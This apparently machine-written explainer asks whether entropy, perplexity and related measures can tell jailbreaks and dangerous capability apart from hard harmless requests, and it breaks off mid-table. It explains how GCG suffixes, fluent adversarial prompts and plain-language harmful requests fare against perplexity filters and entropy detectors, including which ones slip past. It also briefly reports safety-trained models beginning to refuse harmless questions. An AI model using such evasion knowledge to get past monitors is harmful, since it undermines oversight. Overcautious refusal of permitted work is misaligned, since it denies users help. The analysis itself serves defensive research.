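# Can complexity or entropy measures tell dangerous AI capability from ordinary hard inputs?

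## What do complexity and entropy measures capture, and what would they have to tell apart?

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. It works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Anyone who can see those probabilities, or the model's internal state, can compute complexity measures, which are numbers that show how demanding a piece of text was for the model. Examples include how uncertain the model was about the next token, how widely it spread its attention over the earlier text, and how much reasoning it wrote before answering. Some AI safety proposals treat high values as a warning sign, on the assumption that a model under attack, or working on something dangerous, will show unusual internal behavior.

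Suppose a company runs a model for customers and logs the model's uncertainty about each next token and the length of its reasoning. In one conversation, the uncertainty doubles and the reasoning runs to twenty times its usual length. The cause could be an attempted jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards), a task that could do real damage, or a graduate student's request for a hard proof. The company would want to block the jailbreak and leave the student alone, so these measures are useful only if what they capture differs between such cases.

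### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

Take a single prediction, and suppose only four tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the likely token appears, the surprisal is about 0.04 bits; if one of the others appears, it is 6.6 bits. Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average, before anyone knows which token will come:

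H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For these four probabilities it comes to about 0.24 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, the most that four options allow. With n options the ceiling is log₂ n, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens caps entropy at a little under 16 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which makes every value about 30% smaller.)

Perplexity turns surprisal into a measure for a whole text. Average the surprisal over all T tokens, then undo the logarithm:

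PPL = 2^((1/T) Σ −log₂ p(tokenₜ))

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. Because perplexity is an average, a short improbable passage can have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. A text of four tokens, three with probability 0.97 and one with probability 0.01, has a perplexity of about 3.2. If the same improbable token appears among 99 tokens with probability 0.97, the perplexity is 1.08.

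Entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution, regardless of which token actually appears. Surprisal and perplexity depend on the actual tokens, so they also apply to text the model didn't write. Perplexity measures different things depending on whose text it is computed on. For a user's prompt, it measures how improbable the prompt is to the model, and a string of random characters scores very high. For the model's own answer, it is closer to a measure of confidence, which is how *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it.

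Several things change entropy without changing how dangerous or difficult a request is. Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the model picks a token, is one of them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its definition of token entropy. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the entropy in the example above from 0.24 bits to 1.15, with the same model and question. Access to the model's probabilities also affects measured entropy, because companies that sell models through a programming interface may expose probabilities for only some tokens. The method in *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) combines the remaining probability into a single "other" token, which is one reason its entropies are probably slightly too low.

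A more basic problem is that a model can be uncertain about the next token for different reasons. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about the price of a product. If a model has written "$1," and is split between "699" and "499", it lacks information about the price. If it has written "$1,699 with" and is split between "an" and "the", it is only choosing a phrase. An even split gives one bit of entropy in both places, so entropy alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The literature calls the first kind epistemic (from missing knowledge) and the second aleatoric (from free variation).

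A model's uncertainty varies across the text it writes. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, work through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. About half the values were below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, which is just under one bit if the logarithm is natural. The high values tended to fall on words such as "however", "wait" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction, and the low ones on word endings and pieces of formulas or code.

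*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, and that most reflected different ways of wording the same thing. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mark a step in reasoning. An alarm also has to combine thousands of these values into one score. It could use the mean, the maximum or the trend over the text, and these can give different results.

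### Attention entropy and reasoning length

Transformers, the current type of language model, process each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's position draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Attention gives each of these positions a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so they form a distribution and the entropy formula applies to them unchanged. Attention entropy is low when the model draws on a few earlier tokens and high when it draws a little on many.

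A layer contains many attention heads, each with its own weights, so there are choices to make. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, average the weights over all heads in one layer and then compute

Hₜ = −Σ aₜⱼ log aₜⱼ, divided by log Nₜ

where aₜⱼ is the weight that token t gives to position j, and Nₜ is the number of positions it can see. The division is there because raw attention entropy grows with the length of the text. Perfectly even attention over 4 tokens gives 2 bits, and over 1,024 tokens 10 bits; after the division both give 1. Without this correction an attention alarm would fire on long documents.

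The first token also distorts attention entropy, because models tend to put a large share of their attention on it, a pattern called an attention sink. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. Two teams measuring the same model on the same text could therefore report values that differ by a factor of about two, depending on whether they count that token.

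Attention entropy and next-token entropy are only weakly correlated: Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. A model can spread its probability over many possible next tokens while relying on two or three premises, or give one word a high probability while drawing on the whole page. Li and colleagues also decline to interpret attention entropy as a measure of difficulty. Dentan and colleagues point out that the fast attention software in common use does not make attention weights available, so a company would have to give up some speed to monitor them.

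Reasoning length is a much simpler measure. It is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. Each token takes one more run of the model, so the count tracks the computation used for the answer. The count also depends on how a model splits words into tokens (one Llama model needs four for "Colosseum", Lincroft and colleagues note), and some models have low, medium and high reasoning settings that change the length for the same question. Greater length doesn't reliably indicate a better answer either. In tests by Chen and colleagues, longer answers mostly went with lower accuracy.

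### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

Every measure so far, except those based on attention, uses the model's final output. Some proposed alarms use its intermediate layers instead, through a technique called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*.

At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token position, 1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2. Each layer revises the list. After the last layer the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies that same last step too early. With h for the list at layer ℓ and W for the unembedding matrix,

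scores at layer ℓ = W h

and the result is roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop there. In one of nostalgebraist's examples GPT-2 reads a sentence about GPT-3 that breaks off at "an aut". A middle layer favors "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive".

The lens gives a distribution at every layer, and each distribution has an entropy. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, compute this entropy for each token of a prompt at eight depths and look for patterns that mark jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues use the lens to measure effort as the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Both are complexity measures in the sense used here, and both have the lens's faults.

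The lens's main fault is that the unembedding matrix is fitted to the final layer's format, and a middle layer may store its information differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists this as a critical limitation. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues applied the lens to two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, and in more than half the layers the top prediction was often the input token. High entropy in a middle layer may therefore mean that the model has not settled on a next token, or only that the lens fits badly at that depth. The technique is also correlational. Lincroft and colleagues stress that it shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model goes on to use. Nikolenko and colleagues note that wording, tokenization and prompt length all affect their entropy values,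 and they do not claim to measure gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Harmful input, capability limit, dangerous capability

An alarm based on these measures could be meant to support any of three claims: that the input is harmful, that the model is near the limit of its ability, or that the model has (or is using) a dangerous capability. Discussions often switch between these claims as if they were the same.

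A request is harmful if fulfilling it would help someone cause harm, whether or not the model is able to fulfill it. Harmfulness is therefore a property of the input and its context. For example, a request for help breaking into a bank's computers is just as harmful when the model is too weak to help. Most experiments in this area test for harmfulness in this sense, since they start from prompts that somebody has labeled harmful or harmless. Nikolenko and colleagues state that they do not check whether a jailbreak prompt would have worked.

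Being near the limit is a relation between a task and a model. Test theory has a standard way to write it, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a = 1, its chance of success is 88% on a task two units easier than that and 12% on a task two units harder. The capability limit is the difficulty beyond which the model mostly fails. Whether an input is at the limit therefore depends on the model, and the same proof can be beyond a small model's limit and well within a large one's.

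A model's limit also means little until someone names the kind of task, because one model has different limits on different kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged". The leading systems of early 2026 answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it or the model exercised it without control. The examples in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include cyberattack, knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and unconstrained autonomy. Such an ability is a property of the model, present even while the model is converting recipes, whereas its use happens in a particular run. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues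 (2026) explicitly distinguish dangerous capability, which is a potential, from realized harm, which also depends on the user's intent, where the model is deployed and any filter on the output. They separately measure what a model knows, how well it resists attempts to extract that knowledge, and how usable its output is when extraction succeeds. Among twelve commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted extraction.

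Complexity measures describe a run, meaning one pass of one model over one text. The perplexity of a prompt comes closest to describing the input itself, but it also depends on the model. Each of the three claims therefore requires a further inference, and claims about dangerous capability require the largest. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, even tests built for the purpose cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so it would be surprising if the entropy of a single conversation could. As of late 2026, no known study has directly compared a complexity measure with dangerous capability; researchers have mostly measured harmful prompts, difficulty and correctness.

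The claims are easy to confuse even with the full text of a run. A model that fails to do what a user asked may have been unable to, or it may have declined because the request was harmful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only the second case as a refusal. In ordinary conversation, the form of the reply does not reliably show which case it is, so the study uses another language model as a judge. An operator who sees only a complexity or entropy score has less information than that judge.

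### Difficulty and harm are separate questions

A request can be easy or hard for a given model, and it can be harmless or harmful, and all four combinations occur.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Convert a recipe from cups to grams | Prove a difficult theorem in number theory |
| Harmful | Write a message to intimidate a coworker | Find an unknown flaw in a company's network in order to break in |

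An alarm for harm has to fire on the harmful requests in the bottom row, while an alarm that responds to difficulty fires on the hard requests in the right-hand column. Both stay silent on the recipe and fire on the break-in, so a test that uses only those two kinds of request cannot tell them apart. A test that includes the theorem and the threatening message can, because a difficulty alarm flags the harmless theorem and misses the threatening message.

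An input can be hard for a detector to classify but easy to answer. In research on detectors, a "hard negative" is a harmless case that a detector easily mistakes for a harmful one, often because the wording is close. Nikolenko and colleagues use a set of such prompts, deliberately written in a style similar to harmful requests. Another example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, which is trivial to answer but hard for a filter to classify. From here on, "hard benign input" means a harmless request that is difficult, unusual, or close in topic or wording to a harmful one. An alarm has to handle all of these, though it may fail on them for different reasons.

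### How to score an alarm

Suppose an operator has ten past conversations, knows which were harmful, and has one score for each, such as its mean entropy in bits. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Difficulty | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | hard | yes |
| 0.80 | hard | no |
| 0.70 | hard | yes |
| 0.60 | hard | no |
| 0.50 | hard | yes |
| 0.40 | easy | no |
| 0.30 | easy | no |
| 0.25 | easy | yes |
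| 0.20 | easy | no |
| 0.10 | easy | no |

With a threshold of 0.45, the alarm flags five conversations, three harmful and two harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the alarm flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The alarm misses one harmful case, the easy one. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false-positive rate to 17% and raises precision to 67%, but the alarm then misses two of the four harmful cases. Precision, unlike the false-positive rate, also depends on how rare harmful cases are in the traffic.

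Because both figures change with the threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks the cases backwards. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. The harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

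The AUROC of 0.71 looks like a modest but real signal of harm, but it comes entirely from the fact that most of the harmful requests happened to be hard and most of the harmless ones easy. The five hard conversations form six pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, and the harmful case has the higher entropy score in three. The five easy conversations form four such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in two. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 in both groups, so the entropy score carries no information about harm once difficulty is fixed. A comparison has matched difficulty when its harmful and harmless cases are equally hard. Without matched difficulty, even an AUROC of 0.95 may measure difficulty alone.

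## Why might danger show up in these numbers, and why might plain difficulty look the same?

Some attacks on language models show up clearly in these measures. An attacker can use a program to write the jailbreak. One well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens for others that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, and only a tiny fraction of possible strings are readable, so the result is usually gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks on Google's Gemini models, gives an example containing the words "thinks shipped UNT Youtube ascent Finale". Such text has very high perplexity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught every attack that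 GCG produced.

Attackers can respond by making the program favor fluent text as well. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) give a reason why entropy might still rise. Where many next tokens are plausible, the program has more to choose from without making the text look odd. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore look for a sustained rise in entropy instead of improbable words.

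Severe harm may also take a lot of work. A threatening message takes a few sentences, but breaking into a company's network means mapping it, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. If the worst outcomes all need long chains of steps like this, a monitor that looked only at long runs would miss few of them. This argument rests on plausibility, and even if every catastrophe needed long reasoning, most long reasoning could still be harmless.

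An operator might also want to know that a model is near the limit of its capability, because an agent with access to real systems can do damage simply by failing. Uncertainty seems a natural sign of this limit. When a model doesn't know the answer to a difficult question, its output distribution tends to flatten, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small mathematics model answer each of 500 competition problems 20 times. Mean token entropy was 0.371 for wrong answers and 0.177 for right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of the problems, and on 88% of those the wrong answers had the higher entropy. The problem's difficulty cannot explain this difference, because the comparison is between answers to the same problem, so entropy carries some information about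 error.

However, the same experiment weakens the case for inferring a capability limit from signs of error. When the model answered incorrectly, entropy was lower on problems it rarely solved than on problems it usually solved, indicating less uncertainty on the problems it found harder.

Finally, entropy and perplexity take little extra computation because a model already computes its next-token probabilities, while a separate safety classifier is often another full language model. Even a weak signal could therefore be useful for choosing which requests to send to the classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used this approach to cut calls to one such classifier by 17–22% on mostly harmless traffic.

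### Refusals have low entropy

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, report what looks like a direct link between entropy and harm. They made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four small open models and compared the entropy of refusals with that of harmful replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, mean entropy was 0.477 for refusals and 1.161 for harmful replies, and the other three models showed gaps in the same direction. They suggest that safety training gives a model a few stock phrases for refusing, whereas harmful replies are unfamiliar to it. They then trained the models to prefer their own low-entropy replies, without telling them which prompts were harmful. The share of jailbreaks that the Llama model resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%.

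I would expect much of that gap even if entropy had nothing to do with harm.

Refusals are formulaic, so most real answers are less predictable than refusals, whether or not they are harmful. An alarm for dangerous capability would instead need to compare harmful answers with harmless answers to equally hard questions. This reading fits one side effect of training, which is that a model sometimes began to refuse harmless questions too as training went on.

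Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, built a safeguard that reacts to the opposite change, a drop in entropy. It checks the entropy at the end of each line of a model's reasoning and, when the value falls below a threshold, inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is safe. They interpret low entropy as a moment when the model has committed to a course, and they stress that a drop does not by itself indicate anything unsafe. They measured an average entropy of 1.451 just before harmful passages and 1.482 just before safe ones.

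Both methods made models safer in their authors' tests, although one rewards low entropy and the other intervenes when entropy is low. The results don't conflict, because one team averaged entropy over whole replies and the other measured it at particular points in the reasoning. But they don't support a general rule that high entropy means danger.

### Software that halts on a number

Developers have already built on the idea. *llmosafe*, a small open-source library, halts a program when an entropy value exceeds 50,000 on a scale from 0 to 65,535. The name suggests that the value comes from a language model, but it comes from a small text classifier inside the library. The classifier estimates the probability p that a text is an attempt at manipulation, and the library computes

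entropy = 65,535 × 4p(1 − p)

This curve, like Shannon entropy, peaks at p = 0.5. (A separate keyword check can raise the value.) It is above the 50,000 threshold when p is between about 0.26 and 0.74, so the alarm fires when the classifier is uncertain. A text that the classifier rates 95% likely to be manipulation scores only about 12,450, and the library uses a different gauge for it. According to the documentation, "unusual but benign text" can trigger a halt, the library is not an AI safety library, and its name came from a language model's hallucination.

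A developer's post on a Google forum, *Exploring a fail-closed, pre-semantic safety kernel for LLMs (research prototype)*, describes a prototype that receives numerical signals from the system around it and either lets the model continue or halts it, "without interpreting meaning, intent, or content". The developer presents it as an early experiment and asks for feedback. Once halted, the model stays halted, so a single false alarm during a difficult proof would end the work.

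### Predictions and consequences

Entropy is computed from a prediction alone, so it doesn't measure what happens when somebody acts on the text. Perplexity has the same limitation, and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with three short sentences scored by GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. Adding one letter changed the score far more than reversing the meaning did.

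*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false alarms. Harmful requests in ordinary English, meanwhile, can have low perplexity. The perplexity filter that caught every GCG attack let through every prompt in AdvBench, a collection of such requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues likewise observe that normal and malicious requests have similar entropy, and that the entropy shifts when a machine-written string is added. A perplexity filter can therefore detect attacks that use these strings, but not harmful requests made in plain words.

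### How a pure difficulty score reaches 0.85

A score that responds only to difficulty can do even better than the 0.71 in the ten-conversation example. Suppose it has two values, "hard" and "easy", and that 10% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones are hard (these figures are invented). The table lists the possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. A tie counts as half a success.

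| Harmful request | Harmless request | Share of pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | easy | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1 |
| hard | hard | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | ½ |
| easy | easy | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | ½ |
| easy | hard | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.72 + ½(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.85, which many papers would report as a useful detector. Now compare hard harmful requests only with hard harmless ones. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the same is true among the easy requests. In terms of probability,

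P(harmful | score, difficulty) = P(harmful | difficulty)

so once the difficulty is known, the score adds nothing.

Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, an alarm that flags every hard request flags 800 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate is 10%, but this average hides large differences between users. The alarm flags every question from a mathematician who sends only hard ones, and nothing from someone who asks only for recipes. The rate therefore depends on who uses the service. If 60% of harmless requests are hard, the same alarm has a false-positive rate of 60% and an AUROC of 0.60.

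If harmful requests are harder on average, an alarm that responds to difficulty does better than guessing, and here it catches 80% of them. But this depends entirely on a pattern in the traffic, which attackers can change by asking for easy things or by splitting a hard task into easy parts. An operator would also need to know that the pattern exists.

### The precedent from image models

Researchers working on images ran into a similar confusion years earlier. A generative image model can assign a likelihood to any image, which suggests using one to reject inputs unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then gave it photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

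They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by the number of color values in it. A lower value means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar house numbers than to the familiar kind of photograph. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same reversal, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

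Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced the problem to image complexity. They simplified images of random noise in steps until each was a single flat color, and the likelihood rose at every step. They also measured the complexity of images from many collections by their compressed size, using ordinary compression methods such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. A compression program that had never seen the training data would have spotted unfamiliar images about as well as these models did.

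Their correction subtracts the compressed size from the model's surprisal, both in bits per dimension:

S = −log₂ p(image) / dimensions − compressed bits / dimensions

A high S means the model predicts the image poorly for an image of that complexity. For house numbers, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, raising the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736 with one model and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with another. *Resultant* (2024) argues more generally that complexity cannot explain the failure when familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex.

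Complexity may not be the full explanation even for house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that simple images can occupy a region so thin that it holds almost no total probability, even though the model gives them a high density. The precedent is still close to the case of language models, because bits per dimension is the image counterpart of average surprisal per token. It shows that a score can follow complexity so closely that it ranks cases in the reverse of the order its users need.

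Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a better model would not necessarily help. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of an input x among familiar data. Whether x comes from somewhere else depends on a ratio,

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and p(x) supplies only the bottom half. The same reasoning applies to harm. To judge whether a prompt is harmful, an operator needs to know how much more common such prompts are among harmful requests than among harmless ones, and a prompt's perplexity does not contain that comparison.

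### Uncertainty from ambiguity and from ignorance

Li, Lu and colleagues make a related criticism of image classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be uncertain about which of the two labels fits, but it has no output for a picture that shows neither. If an airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other. Classifiers can also be uncertain about familiar pictures. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, show several objects and could correctly take more than one label. Uncertainty separated these from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

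The uncertainty about photographs with several objects is aleatoric, not epistemic, since it comes from ambiguity. A standard way to separate the two kinds is to train several copies of a model and compare their predictions:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the copies + disagreement between the copies

Suppose two copies answer a yes-or-no question. If both give 50% to each answer, the average prediction and each copy's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one copy is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average prediction is still 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each copy's own entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. A single copy's entropy cannot show this disagreement, and running several copies gives up much of the compute savings that made these measures attractive.

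Ambiguity can raise or lower a language model's uncertainty scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several correct answers raised the scores even when the model was right. When a question was missing information, models often picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so the scores stayed misleadingly low. The scores don't reliably reveal ignorance either. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), small models gave wrong answers in which every token had a probability above 0.999.

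Even a perfect measure of a model's ignorance would be a poor guide to dangerous capability, because a capability is something the model can do. Suppose two models are asked to help with the same cyberattack. The weaker one guesses at each step, while the stronger one knows the method and writes it out with little uncertainty. An alarm for epistemic uncertainty would flag the weaker model but miss the stronger one, which could help the attacker. The alarm might still help prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files because it misunderstood a task.

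## Can token entropy or perplexity tell harmful prompts from difficult harmless ones?

Token entropy and perplexity can detect some program-generated attacks, but they are much worse at telling a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. None of the main studies grades its harmless prompts by how hard they are to answer, so the evidence about difficult prompts is indirect. Much of it comes from the harmless prompts that detectors wrongly flag.

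### Perplexity filters and their false alarms

The simplest detector flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested this on 1,407 attack prompts they generated with GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts, computing perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, far higher than normal English. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and the causes of their high perplexity included code, formulas, misspellings and words from other languages.

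A perplexity threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag those harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas also used prompt length in tokens. The strings GCG adds make its prompts both long and improbable, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. A small classifier using both measures caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its reported scores imply at most a handful of false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts. However, it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks because they were ordinary prose with normal perplexity.

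The harmless prompts included about 25,000 from Platypus, a collection of science and logic problems. Many of these are difficult, yet the classifier must have flagged very few of them, probably because perplexity depends on a prompt's wording and hard questions are often worded simply. For example, a request to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is one plain English sentence. A perplexity filter would mostly pass a mathematician's prompts if they were written in sentences, but it might flag a pasted line of symbols. Adding prompt length as a second measure helps only with short pastes, since a long harmless passage of improbable text resembles a GCG attack in both length and perplexity.

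*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested perplexity filters on harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions. On average, a plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of the prompts, and one that checks a prompt in chunks of ten tokens wrongly flagged 8.9%. The rates depend on which model computes the perplexity. With one model the plain filter flagged 2.7% of the prompts, and with another it flagged 11.1%. The paper calls perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed". Because the prompts were normal instructions, the results don't show how often these filters would flag unusually hard or strange requests.

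The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so it let all of those harmful requests through. About one normal instruction in sixteen had a higher perplexity than every one of them.

Perplexity filters have since been added to developer software, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library. Its documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* describes two rules, one of which flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65. This rule catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. The threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the figure of 49 follows from that choice.

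The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79. For example, it flags a prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20, which scores 100. The rule flags long, predictable text, so it is probably better suited to jailbreaks that people write in ordinary prose. It catches 31.19% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 7.44%. NVIDIA inspected the false alarms and found that many resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

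An operator who turns on both rules flags some prompts for being too improbable and others for being too predictable for their length. NVIDIA warns that both rules produce significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code.

### A running sum of entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues aim to catch more fluent attacks by their sustained rise in entropy, using an adapted version of a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Their detector works in four steps.

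1. The model reads the system prompt, which is the same in every conversation. The detector records the entropy at each token and takes the median as its baseline. It also computes a typical spread around the median.
2. As the model reads the user's prompt, the detector converts each entropy into a standardized value, Z = (entropy − median) / spread. A value of 2 means two spreads above the baseline.
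3. It adds these values to a running sum that cannot fall below zero: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).
4. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

Suppose the median is 2.0, the spread is 0.5 and the threshold is 5 (invented numbers).

| Token | Entropy | Standardized value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | +2 | 4 |
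| 6 | 3.5 | +3 | 7 |

The alarm comes at token 6. The sum was last zero at token 3, so the detector estimates that the suspicious part began at token 4. The drop after token 1 cancels out the brief rise there.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six open models with 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by a suffix from one of five attack programs. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them questions in many languages and half general instructions, chosen so that their perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks.

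Plain perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across the six models, as the matching more or less guarantees. The running-sum detector reached 0.82 to 0.91. Windowed perplexity, which scores a prompt by its least predictable short stretch, is a tougher comparison. Its best version for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91. The detector scored higher on four models, the same on one, and lower on Vicuna-7B (0.82 against 0.85).

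This study comes closest, among those on prompts, to a test with matched difficulty. But it matches prompts by perplexity, and a prompt with high perplexity may be easy to answer, such as a simple question in a language the model has seldom seen. Also, every harmful prompt in the test has a machine-written suffix and no harmless prompt does, so a high AUROC cannot show whether the detector responds to the harmful content or to the suffix.

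The timing of the alarms suggests that the detector responds to the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, no alarm came during the harmful request itself, which precedes the suffix. Those requests are short, so the sum has little time to build up, but a harmful request in plain words would probably not trigger an alarm.

### About a fifth of harmless prompts

The false-positive rate for LLaMA-2-7B follows from two figures that Alshaalan and Rodrigues report. One is that 20.45% of the detector's alarms fell on harmless prompts, which makes its precision 0.7955. The other is an F1 of 0.818. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of attacks caught:

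F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for recall gives about 0.84, or 852 of the 1,012 attacks. If those 852 are 79.55% of all alarms, the other 20.45% are about 219 harmless prompts, which is 22% of the 1,012. This rate is derived rather than reported, and it is approximate because the F1 is an average over five splits of the data.

Direct measurements on a smaller, separate set of prompts gave a similar result. The detector flagged 29% of harmless prompts when their perplexities were similar to those of the attacks, 20% when they were about twice as high, and 18% when they were three times as high. It caught 83–84% of the attacks each time. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reset the threshold for each condition, so the results might differ with one fixed threshold. Still, the running sum clearly does more than measure improbable text, since a windowed perplexity filter flagged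 99% of the harmless prompts in the condition where the detector flagged 18%.

A fifth of harmless prompts would be far too many to flag if each flag blocked a user, but it may be tolerable in a first-stage filter that passes flagged prompts to a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues advise against using the detector alone and recommend auditing its false positives across languages and subjects.

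They also tested how much of the result was due to entropy. The table shows F1 on LLaMA-2-7B for four versions of the detector.

| | Using surprisal | Using entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
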